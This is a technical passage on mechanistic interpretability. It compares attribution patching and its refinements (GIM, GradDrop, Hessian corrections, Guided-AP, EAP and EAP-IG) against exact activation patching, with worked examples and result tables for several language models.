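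On average across many layers, repair by normalisation amounted to about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, and setting negative values to zero produces a positive average even from pure noise. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of all self-repair, but they measured it as a share of the direct effect.

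Much of this repair disappears if the metric is the difference between two logits, because the rescaling then multiplies a smaller number. Rushing and Nanda also suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation fixed while ablating.

They argue that self-repair does limited damage to the search for circuits. The search only requires deciding whether each component matters, and a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that they can still be identified when repair hides part of their effect. However, they warn that repair can be complete on narrow sets of prompts, which circuit studies typically use. Components near the cutoff may also be misclassified, because the amount of repair differs between them.

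### Redundant tokens in one attention head

Edin and colleagues describe a form of self-repair inside a single attention head. Suppose a head gives three tokens the attention weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), their values are (1, 1, 0), and the metric is the head's output, which is 1. If we greatly lower the first token's attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the second token. The weights become (0, 1, 0) and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if we lower both scores, which moves the weight to the third token.

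The gradient is zero as well. In the earlier notation, with w for the attention weights and g for the gradients with respect to them, the gradient for the first score is

∂m/∂s₁ = w₁[w₂(g₁ − g₂) + w₃(g₁ − g₃)] = 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0

Here each g equals the token's value. The first term vanishes because the two attended tokens carry the same information, and the second vanishes because the third token has no weight. The same happens with any number of tokens if all the tokens with substantial weight have the same g. Every earlier component that acts through these scores then gets almost no credit for where the head attends.

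Neither attention weight is close to 0 or 1 here, so this is not the case where one token has taken nearly all the attention. The query-key correction, which recomputes the softmax exactly, solves the problem for queries but not for keys. Patching the query changes all the scores and can move attention to the third token, so the corrected estimate detects the query's effect. Patching one key changes only one score, and the correct effect of that patch is zero.

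GIM, short for gradient interaction modifications, leaves the forward pass alone and makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes each softmax at a higher temperature, which means dividing the attention scores by 2 before exponentiating them. This spreads the weights more evenly.
- It treats the scale factor in each normalisation as a constant.
- It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two activations: attention weight by value, query by key, and the two branches of a gated MLP block.

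The temperature change is meant to address the redundant tokens. If the weights are (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), the formula gives a gradient of 0.005 for the first score. At a temperature of 2, the weights become about (0.467, 0.467, 0.066) and the same formula gives 0.031. The gradient is larger because the third token, whose value differs from the other two, now has more weight. If its weight were exactly zero, as in the idealised example, the gradient would remain zero at any temperature.

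For a product m = ab, gradient times activation gives each factor a score of ab, for a total of 2ab. Halving each score to ab/2 makes the total equal m. But setting either factor to zero removes all of ab, so the halved score is only half the effect of removing that factor.

### Does GIM give better scores?

Edin and colleagues first checked whether the problem exists in real models. Where several tokens contributed to a head's output, they lowered the two largest attention scores separately and then together. Lowering both usually had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. They estimated these effects from the gradients just after the attention step instead of rerunning the later layers, so that no other component could compensate.

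They then compared GIM with other gradient methods on seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and six datasets, covering tasks such as fact-checking and sentiment classification. One test removes input tokens in order of score, highest first, and measures the average fraction of the output lost. A larger loss is better. For Llama-3.2 1B on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the loss was 0.62 for GIM, 0.39 for gradient times input and 0.28 for integrated gradients. AttnLRP, an earlier set of altered backward rules and the source of the halving step, reached 0.60. GIM had the best result in most combinations of model and dataset.

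A test of GIM on hidden representations replaced activations with their layer average, one layer at a time. On Llama-3.2 1B, GIM clearly outperformed attribution patching and integrated gradients in the early layers, but integrated gradients was slightly ahead in the middle and late layers.

These results don't establish that GIM works by undoing self-repair. Fixing the normalisation and halving the gradients improved results substantially even without the temperature change. Adding the temperature change helped most models further but sometimes hurt Qwen-2.5 1.5B. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that a higher temperature alters the gradients in several ways, and that they can't show which is responsible.

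Zhang and Wang checked GIM against exact patching of single heads and found it less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. They averaged the error over the five heads with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 54.7% |
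| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 71.4% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1% | 41.4% |

The exception is the last row, where the task is to complete a date with a later year. GIM was also worse than attribution patching at identifying the heads with the largest effects in 17 of 18 comparisons. For factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, 46% of attribution patching's top five heads were in the true top five, compared with 24% of GIM's. Scale alone can't explain this, because multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change their order.

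The disagreement arises partly because the two groups measure different effects. Zhang and Wang ask what happens when one head changes and everything else responds normally. For the redundant pair, that effect is zero, so a method that credits both units is wrong. Edin and colleagues' tests remove features cumulatively, so a redundant feature matters once its partner has also been removed. Zhang and Wang describe GIM's target as the faithfulness of a circuit's connections, but the 2025 tests removed tokens and hidden representations, not connections.

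The difference in targets may not explain all of GIM's error. GIM could also be less accurate because it distorts gradients where nothing is redundant. For example, Kramár and colleagues' toy model showed that holding the normalisation fixed often makes the estimate worse for small patches. Neither paper reports the test that would separate these explanations, which is to ablate pairs of heads and check whether GIM's extra credit goes to the redundant ones.

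Zhang and Wang's results are also mixed. In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts, GIM lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.6% for attention heads and from 35.2% to 31.4% for MLP neurons scored before their nonlinear function. But for the model's five most important heads on factual recall, it raised the error from 68.7% to 75.1%. GIM may therefore improve scores for the many heads with small effects while worsening them for the few that matter most.

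### Effects that nearly cancel

Compensation can also make gradient estimates fragile even when the intervention is informative. Suppose patching a neuron changes the metric by 10 along the direct path and by −9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient gets the direct part right but overestimates the size of the indirect part by 10%, it gives −9.9 instead of −9, and the total estimate is 0.1, which is 90% too low. If it underestimates the indirect part by 10% instead, the total estimate is 1.9.

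In general,

relative error of the total = relative error of the indirect part × |indirect effect| / |total effect|

The multiplier is 9 in this example. It falls to 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, if later layers undo 70% of a direct effect, as McGrath and colleagues found for some attention layers. Stronger compensation therefore makes a component's total effect smaller and harder to estimate.

Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, and each time blocks the gradient from flowing through one layer's contribution to the residual stream. Paths that avoid the blocked layer keep their full gradient. The final score of a component is

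(1/(L − 1)) × Σ |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|

where the sum runs over all layers. The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero.

Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 10, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any one of the other ten layers gives 0.1. The score is (10 + 0 + 1)/11 = 1. It matches the true effect only by coincidence, since a 32-layer model would give 0.42. But both scores are far above 0.1, so the neuron is much more likely to be selected for exact patching.

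GradDrop scores have no sign and no meaningful sum, so they are useful only for ranking. They also favour components with large direct effects. If later layers compensated for the neuron completely, its patching effect would be 0, but its GradDrop score in the 12-layer model would still be 10/11. Kramár and colleagues accept false positives like this because exact patching reveals them. Some researchers might welcome them, since they flag components whose contribution self-repair hides.

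The evidence for GradDrop comes from Pythia models. On the pair of prompts about Barcelona and Beijing, it greatly improved the ranks of the worst false negatives among neurons in Pythia-12B. Kramár and colleagues highlight three of these neurons and divide each one's direct effect by its total effect, because a high ratio suggests cancellation. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that have any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. For attention components on the same prompts, most of the improvement came from the query-key correction.

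GradDrop needs L extra backward passes, or about half as many if the implementation reuses intermediate results. The extra computation is worthwhile mainly for a single pair of prompts. Near-cancellation depends on the exact sizes of the opposing effects, which vary between prompts, so a neuron that attribution patching misses on one pair will often score highly on another. For many pairs, Kramár and colleagues recommend omitting GradDrop and averaging the absolute values of the ordinary estimates. Averaging the signed estimates would introduce another kind of cancellation, because a component can raise the metric on some prompts and lower it on others.

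## How large are the errors in language models, and can they be predicted?

Researchers usually use first-order estimates to choose which components to patch exactly, so it matters how large the errors are and whether they can be predicted. Nanda expected attribution patching to work decently for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. "Small" means small relative to the rest of the stream, because normalisation rescales the stream before each block.

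The linear estimate was also inaccurate for the output of the first MLP block in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Nanda thinks this block mostly extends the token embedding. A vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, so a point halfway between two embeddings may not represent anything the later layers can use, and a slope measured at one token is little help in predicting the output at the other. Nanda also guessed that the method would work best near the end of a model and worst where a crucial attention weight moves from near 0 to near 1, or where several features have to change together.

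Nanda blamed normalisation for much of attribution patching's error on the residual stream, but when Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2, the method did not become significantly more accurate. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, patched the residual streams of two robot-control models, where the size rule predicts failure. The estimates closely tracked the real effects in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, so the size of a patch evidently isn't enough to predict whether its estimate is reliable.

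### The error as curvature

Let a be a component's activation, δ the change that the patch makes to it, and m the metric. Taylor's theorem gives

m(a + δ) − m(a) = ∇m · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The left side is the real patching effect, and the first term on the right is the first-order estimate. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of m with respect to the elements of a. The product δᵀHδ measures how quickly the slope in the direction of the patch changes at the start of the patch. The remainder covers changes in curvature over the course of the patch.

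Suppose m = a³ and the patch moves a from 1 to 2, so the true change is 8 − 1 = 7. The slope at 1 is 3, which gives a first-order estimate of 3. The second derivative there is 6, so the curvature term adds ½ × 6 × 1² = 3 and brings the estimate to 6, leaving a remainder of 1.

Splitting the patch into two steps makes the estimate more accurate. From 1 to 1.5, the second-order estimate is 3 × 0.5 + ½ × 6 × 0.5² = 2.25. At 1.5 the slope is 6.75 and the second derivative is 9, so the second step adds 3.375 + 1.125 = 4.5. The total is 6.75, which reduces the remainder from 1 to 0.25. In general, using K steps divides the remainder per step by about K³, so the total remainder over all K steps falls by a factor of about K². Five steps would give 6.96.

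The formula also explains Nanda's rule. Doubling the patch doubles the first-order term but quadruples the curvature term, so the relative error grows with patch size. Zhang and Wang bound the remainder by L‖δ‖³/6, where L is the fastest rate at which the Hessian changes along the patch. When they estimated L from three points on each patch, the bound held for 82% of component-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The violations in GPT-2 were concentrated in the first layer, where L was much larger than in the middle of the network. This fits Nanda's guess that later components are safer.

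Choosing a better slope can improve the estimate as much as adding a second-order term. In the example, the slope halfway along the patch is 6.75, so a first-order estimate from the midpoint is off by only 0.25. Averaging the estimates from the slopes at the two ends gives (3 + 12)/2 = 7.5, which is off by 0.5 in the other direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* derives that, for patches to a whole hidden state, the error from endpoint gradients is also about −2 times the error from midpoint gradients if every pair of prompts appears in both directions. At the position where the model produces its answer, the midpoint estimates were close to the exact effects. But the midpoint gradient for one head requires a run with only that head moved halfway, which takes more compute than patching the head.

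### Measured errors

Zhang and Wang measured the error on 14 combinations of model and task, with models from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B. The tasks were the indirect-object task, completing a range of years with a later year, and completing factual statements. They produced the contrasting prompt by swapping a name in the indirect-object task and by replacing the third token with a random one in the other two. The metric was the log-probability of the right answer.

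They measure error as in the comparison with GIM, by taking the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects as a percentage of the range of true effects. If the true effects run from −0.5 to 1.5, an error of 20% means that the scores of those five heads are off by 0.4 on average.

First-order errors were 15% to 22% on the indirect-object task and 42% to 69% on factual statements. On the year task they were 20% to 44% in three of the four models and 7.4% in the fourth, Gemma-2-2B. The 7.4% figure is doubtful because, according to a note to the same results, the task doesn't work with Gemma's tokenizer, which splits two-digit numbers. Errors weren't reliably smaller in larger models. The error was slightly higher for Llama-3.1-8B than for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, and higher for Gemma-2-9B than for Gemma-2-2B on factual statements. Differences between tasks are harder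 to interpret because the tasks changed their inputs in different ways, and a random token is a cruder change than a swapped name.

The median error over all components is far lower for attention heads, most of which do little on a given task. In Pythia-410M it was 4.1% for heads and 45.4% for the residual stream, and GPT-2 showed the same contrast. Nanda expected this. But for single MLP neurons, which are also very small patches, the median was 35.2% when Zhang and Wang scored the sum entering the neuron and 4.3% when they scored its activation after the nonlinear function.

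Even with large errors, the estimates can be good enough to decide which components to check first. Kramár and colleagues ranked components by estimated effect, then measured their actual effects by patching them in that order. In the Pythia models they tested, this method found the components with the largest effects using significantly less compute than any alternative they tried, except their own refinements of the method.

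### Curvature at the component and beyond it

Zhang and Wang conclude that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds, not from curvature at the patched component. For MLP neurons, they compared the curvature of the activation function, f″(z), with the second derivative of the metric with respect to the neuron's summed input z. The second derivative of the metric was 2 to 66 times larger, depending on the model, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Using ½f″(z)δ² as a correction produced errors above 750%, much worse than no correction.

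The chain rule shows why f″(z) predicts so little:

d²m/dz² = f″(z) · dm/dh + f′(z)² · d²m/dh²

The first term is the neuron's own curvature, f″(z), multiplied by dm/dh, the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's activation. The second comes from curvature downstream of the neuron. Comparing the error with f″(z) alone leaves out dm/dh, which varies widely between neurons and can have either sign. If two neurons have the same f″(z) but slopes of 5 and −0.01, the first term is 500 times as large in magnitude for one as for the other. The correlation could therefore be near zero even if all the error came from the neurons' own functions.

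Zhang and Wang's medians suggest that most of the error for neurons comes from the neuron's own nonlinear function. Patching a neuron before or after this function has the same real effect, but estimating that effect from the value after the function cut the median error from 35.2% to 4.3%. This is also lower than the 11.7% they achieved by applying a second-order correction to the sums entering the neurons, and it requires no extra computation. Their conclusion is safer for attention heads, because they patched each head's output, which enters the residual stream linearly, so all the curvature must come from later computation.

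### Computing the correction

The Hessian of a 768-dimensional activation has 589,824 entries, but the correction needs only its product with one vector, Hδ. Automatic differentiation can compute this product without building the Hessian:

1. Run the model forwards, then backwards to get the gradient g = ∇m, and keep the record of how the backward pass computed it.
2. Take the dot product g · δ, which is a single number.
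3. Run a second backward pass to differentiate that number with respect to a. The result is Hδ.
4. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ, halve it, and add it to the first-order estimate.

For m = a³ at a = 1, g is 3a² and δ is 1. Differentiating g · δ gives 6a = 6, and half of that is 3, the missing second-order term. On Pythia-410M, the procedure took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. The multi-step version repeats the procedure at evenly spaced points along the patch.

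The table shows the percentage error for the five most important heads. The last column gives the error from integrating the gradient along the patch in ten steps, moving one head at a time.

| Task and model | First-order | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Indirect object, Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
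| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Indirect object, Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Later year, Gemma-2-2B (doubtful) | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Later year, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Later year, Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Later year, GPT-2 | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
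| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Facts, Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |
| Facts, Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

The one-step correction reduced the median error over all heads by 72% to 90%. Zhang and Wang's summary gives these percentages as the reduction for the top five heads. For those five, leaving out the doubtful row, one step reduced the error by 4% to 62% in twelve of the thirteen cases and more than doubled it in the other.

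That case, the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, involves unusually large patches, which can make a second-order step overshoot. Suppose m = 1 − e⁻ᵃ, which levels off at 1, and a goes from 0 to 4. The true change is 0.98, but the first-order estimate is 4. The curvature at 0 is −1, so the correction subtracts ½ × 4² = 8, and the new estimate of −4 has the wrong sign and a larger error. Splitting the change into five equal steps and applying the correction at each gives 0.86. The correction also fails when the function is nearly flat at the starting point, as in the earlier example of a saturated attention weight, where the corrected estimate was still far too low.

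Integrating the gradient for one head at a time should converge to that head's real patching effect, so Zhang and Wang treat it as the ceiling on accuracy. Yet on factual statements in Pythia-410M, ten steps of integration still leave an error of 63.9%, almost the same as five second-order steps. More steps don't always help, since on the indirect-object task in the same model the error was 17.3% with ten steps of integration and 18.5% with 35. Because the two methods agree with each other but not with the measured effects on factual statements, the remaining error probably comes from something other than curvature, although both methods could also miss an abrupt change between their steps. The error of 69% may therefore overstate how badly linearity fails on these prompts.

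Better estimates changed the ranking of heads mainly near the top. On the year task in GPT-2, attribution patching's top five contained 70.1% of the true top five, compared with 72.5% after one second-order step and 83.2% after five steps. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, one second-order step raised the overlap of the top ten from 80% to 90%. It also moved L4H11, a head whose effect attribution patching greatly underestimates, closer to its true rank. Over all 144 heads, the rank correlation with the true effects barely changed, from 0.568 to 0.567.

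### The price of a correction

The correction takes little compute if one Hessian-vector product serves every component, as Zhang and Wang describe, and much more if each component needs its own. A shared product is computed from the changes to all the components at once, so each component's share includes its interactions with the others. Suppose m = a₁a₂, both activations are 1, and each patch adds 1. Patching either activation alone raises m by 1, and the first-order estimate is correct because m is linear in each activation. The Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so the shared product gives each component a curvature term of 1. Adding half of that changes the correct estimate of 1 to 1.5.

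Zhang and colleagues compared each head's own curvature with the combined size of its interactions with the other heads, using the indirect-object task in Qwen3-8B. For the median head, the interactions were 5.8 times as large as the curvature when the set contained 32 heads and 77 times as large when it contained all 1,152. Randomly changing signs can average the interactions out, but with this much noise that takes many products.

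Separate products avoid the problem, but they take longer than the exact experiment. On the same model, with factual prompts, one product took about as long as 15 exact patches, partly because the patches ran in batches and the products ran one at a time. In Gemma-2-9B, correcting 256 neurons of one layer in five steps took 169 seconds, while patching all 14,336 neurons in that layer exactly took 125 seconds and left no error. Integrating one head at a time is also slower than patching, because ten steps need ten forward and ten backward passes per head, while a single forward pass would measure the effect. It is useful for testing other estimates but not as a replacement for patching.

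### A score for unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term as a warning. Their reliability score divides its size by the size of the first-order estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇m · δ|

Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. For m = a³ the score is 3/3 = 1, and the real error is 4/3 of the estimate. For the saturated attention weight the score is about 4, which is high enough to mark the estimate as unreliable, though the real error is more than 40 times the estimate. The score is defined as infinite if the first-order estimate is exactly zero. The score can miss an abrupt threshold. In the earlier example of ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 5), the slope is constant around the starting point, so R is 0 even though the estimate overstates the real loss by a third. Most language models use smooth versions of the ReLU, which makes such cases less extreme.

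In Zhang and Wang's test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the rank correlation between the score and the real relative error was 0.48. The score's area under the curve (AUC) for identifying bad estimates, defined as those off by more than 50%, was 0.70. This means that a randomly chosen bad estimate gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components, including 89% of the bad estimates, but 64% of the flags were false alarms.

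They report much higher AUCs after sorting the components into four groups by the size of either the patch or the true effect. Within each of the top three groups, the AUC was above 0.97 in every model. Only the grouping by patch size is usable in practice, because a researcher who is still screening components doesn't know their true effects. Even then, a high AUC within each group doesn't guarantee that one threshold works for all of them. The overall AUC of 0.70, by contrast, includes comparisons between groups as well as the group with the smallest patches. Many of the bad estimates in that group may be harmless, because a large relative error in a tiny effect is small in absolute terms.

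Zhang and Wang propose screening all components with attribution patching, flagging those whose estimates look unreliable, and correcting only those. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, this achieved 97% of the full correction's benefit with 28% of the compute. But the score used for flagging already contains the curvature term, so once it has been computed for a component, the one-step correction takes no extra compute. Flagging makes more sense as a way to choose components for exact patching.

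Kramár and colleagues check for large effects that the estimates missed, using a method that doesn't depend on curvature. They run exact patching on the components with the largest estimates, then patch random subsets of the remaining components, many at a time, and measure the change in the metric. If one of these remaining components has a large effect, the runs that patch it should differ on average from the runs that don't. This lets them put a statistical bound on the size of any missed effect without patching every component separately. Since many components change together, the bound is less informative about a component whose effect depends strongly on the others.

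### Learning the errors from exact patches

Guided-AP, by Zhang and colleagues, uses exact patches of some components to correct the estimates for the rest. It relies on two patterns: the errors of many components tend to have the same sign on a single prompt, and a given component tends to be wrong in the same way across prompts of the same task.

For a single prompt, the method works on one layer of MLP neurons at a time and has a budget of 256 exact patches:

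1. Sort the neurons by the size of their first-order estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch eight neurons from each group exactly.
2. Subtract each of these 64 neurons' estimates from its real effect, and take the median of the differences.
3. Patch the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates.
4. Keep the exact values for the 256 patched neurons, and add the median to the estimates of all the others.

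Using the median matters because a few errors are very large. If five neurons have errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, correcting each estimate by the median of 0.02 leaves four of them within 0.01 of the true value, while correcting by the mean of 0.096 would make those four worse. The median also has to come from a representative sample of neurons. When Zhang and colleagues took it from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction increased the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-9B.

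On the indirect-object task, factual completion and subject–verb agreement, Guided-AP produced less error than spending the same running time on exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates. The error was 17% to 26% lower in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% lower in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% lower in Qwen3-32B, where Guided-AP patched only 1% of the neurons in a layer.

The errors only tend to share a sign. In about half of the combinations of prompt and layer in Gemma, fewer than three quarters of them did. The errors were also small before correction. On the indirect-object task, the summed error of plain attribution patching was about 1.5% of the summed effects, and Guided-AP reduced it to just under 1%. Plain attribution patching could almost always identify the ten neurons with the largest effects, so Guided-AP is more useful for measuring many small effects accurately than for finding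 the important neurons.

How much time Guided-AP saves over exact patching depends on the task. On the indirect-object task, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer to bring the average error in Gemma below 1%, while exact patching of the neurons with the largest estimates took 16.4 seconds. For subject–verb agreement, exact patching was faster than Guided-AP, reaching the target after only 32 neurons and 0.4 seconds. On factual completion, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2%.

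How errors vary across prompts matters more for studies that report a component's average effect over a dataset. Averaging removes errors that vary randomly from prompt to prompt, but not errors that recur. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 groups of calibration prompts, calculated the average error of each head they had measured, and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new groups.

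On factual completion, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, with no exact patches on the new prompts. The measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. Using the same 1,600 measurements directly as estimates of the average effects gave 6 to 15 times as much error, because a head's effect varies too much between prompts for a few measurements to average out. The errors of the first-order estimates were more consistent.

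The correction can also make estimates worse. It reduces a head's error only if it has the same sign as that head's real average error and is less than twice as large. On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%, probably because the method measured heads on the calibration prompts where their estimates were largest, and their errors on those prompts weren't typical. For subject–verb agreement, the results were too uncertain to establish a benefit.

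Zhang and colleagues also used the calibration measurements to choose which heads to patch on new prompts, with mixed results. With 16 exact patches per prompt and a projected 10,000 prompts, this method had 12% less error than patching the heads with the largest estimates on the indirect-object task in Qwen3-8B, but 29% more in Qwen2.5-7B. On factual completion it was worse in both models, because the largest estimates were already a good guide to the largest errors.

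Calibration takes time, so using it to correct the averages or choose heads is worthwhile only in long analyses. Where correcting the averages helped, it made up for the calibration time after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. Choosing heads took up to 24,000 prompts to do so at the smallest budget. For an analysis of 100 prompts, using the time for exact patches of the largest estimates was better in every setting tested.

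## Do averaged gradients and altered backward passes give better scores?

Corrections such as the Hessian term start from the ordinary gradient and adjust the estimate afterwards. Other methods change the gradient itself, either by averaging it over several inputs or by altering the rules of the backward pass. Researchers use these methods mainly to find circuits, which requires scores for the connections between components as well as for the components.

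### Scoring connections

In a transformer, the input to a component is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so every component has a connection to every later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections. Patching the connection from u to v means replacing u's contribution to v's input with its value on the contrasting prompt, while u's contributions to all other components stay the same. Edge attribution patching (EAP), by Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effect as

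score of u → v = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥm

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the original and contrasting prompts, and ∇ᵥm is the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input on the original prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply these numbers for every connection.

By the chain rule, the scores of a component's outgoing connections add up to its attribution patching score. Suppose a component u feeds two later components, its output rises by 2, and the gradients at their inputs are 0.5 and −0.4. The connections score 1 and −0.8, so u scores only 0.2. Scoring connections can reveal opposing effects that nearly cancel in the component's own score.

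Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which measures the exact effect of patching each connection in turn and discards connections with little effect. Researchers had already worked out circuits by hand for the three test tasks. EAP recovered the known circuit best on two of them, and ACDC did best on the third.

The scores were nevertheless poor estimates of the real effects. On a small model that completes Python docstrings, the R² between EAP scores and exact patching effects was only 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. Syed and colleagues infer from this that EAP makes connections look about twice as important as they are, but the slope mostly reflects scatter, not a consistent doubling. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so an ordinary regression line would have a slope of 0.52 even if both sets of scores had the same spread.

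Matching a circuit found by hand is also a weak test. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) took the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the components in the known indirect-object circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for the task of completing a later year reached 51%.

### Averaging over blended inputs

Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over five blends of the two prompts' embeddings. With e for the original embeddings and e′ for the contrasting ones,

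score of u → v = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/5) Σₖ ∇ᵥm, with the gradient at e′ + (k/5)(e − e′) for k = 1 to 5

The last blend is the original prompt, so using a single step gives plain EAP.

Unlike integrating over the component's own activation, blending the embeddings changes every component at once. The formula also multiplies the average gradient by the total change in u's output, whereas conductance multiplies each gradient by the change in that output at that step. The scores therefore need not add up to the change in the metric, as with internal influence.

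Marks and colleagues instead blend the activations, setting the outputs of one layer's attention heads or MLP block partway between their two values and running the rest of the model from there. Each layer's heads and each MLP block need their own passes, because changing an early layer also changes the later ones. In Hanna and colleagues' comparison, this slower method found about equally faithful circuits. Neither method changes one connection at a time, so adding steps doesn't make the scores converge to the exact patching effects.

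Averaging also makes it possible to use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities are from those on the original prompt. This metric works for any task because the researcher doesn't have to specify right and wrong answers. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, on the original prompt, so its gradient there is also zero. EAP, which doesn't average, therefore gives every connection a score of zero.

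Suppose the divergence is a², with a = 0 on the original prompt and a = 1 on the contrasting one. The slope, 2a, is 0 at the original prompt, so EAP gives a score of 0, although the real change is 1. In the five blends, a is 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the average slope and the EAP-IG score are both 0.8.

### Six tasks on GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues built circuits by starting at the logits and working backward. At each step, they added the connection with the largest absolute score among those leading into a component already in the circuit. They then gave every connection outside the circuit its value from the contrasting prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on the contrasting prompt.

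| Task | Example prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "…John gave a bottle of milk to" | Exact patching scores quickly exceed 0.8; EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | Exact scores are better up to 500 connections; all methods eventually exceed 0.8 |
| Later year | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | EAP-IG beats EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
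| Country of a capital | "Tirana, the capital of" | EAP-IG beats EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | EAP's circuits fail completely below 1,000 connections; EAP-IG's do not |
| Category of a word | "diamonds, and other" | With KL divergence, EAP-IG reaches full faithfulness at 2,000 connections; EAP gets halfway |

On subject–verb agreement, EAP left out the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP block, which the circuit needed. Many of the heads it selected had no incoming connections, so pruning removed them. Pruning left nothing of the circuits with 100 and 200 connections.

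On the category task, circuits found by EAP-IG with KL divergence even outperformed circuits built from exact patching scores. Hanna and colleagues warn that this may be because the EAP-IG circuits left out important heads that normally lower the model's performance.

EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the exact effects than EAP's did, with correlations always above 0.8. But its errors were about as large as EAP's, and its ranking of all connections was further from the exact one. Its ranking was closer only for roughly the top 50 connections. The circuits therefore improve because EAP-IG ranks a few crucial connections correctly, not because its estimates are better in general.

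Averaging two gradients, one on the original prompt and one on the contrasting prompt, gave most of that improvement without blending. It worked as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again did better than EAP wherever the two clearly differed, but Hanna and colleagues did not compute exact patching scores for those models.

### A path that avoids flat regions

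Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that the straight path wastes steps where the gradient is close to zero. For one connection on the indirect-object task, the gradient was nearly flat over the first and last fifths of the path. EAP-GP chooses its path step by step:

1. Start from the activation on the original prompt.
2. Find the gradient of the squared difference between the model's current output and its output with the contrasting activation.
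3. Take a step of fixed length in the direction that reduces this difference fastest, and repeat.
4. Average the metric's gradients over the points visited and multiply by the total change in activation.

They kept 2.5% of GPT-2 small's connections and compared the resulting circuits:

| Method | Faithfulness, indirect object | Faithfulness, later year | Time, indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
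| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

The circuits improved, but the argument about flat regions doesn't explain why. An average of the slope over the whole change should include the flat regions. For the clipped unit in the earlier example, averaging over the full path gives the correct score of 1, but averaging over only the steep half would give 2.

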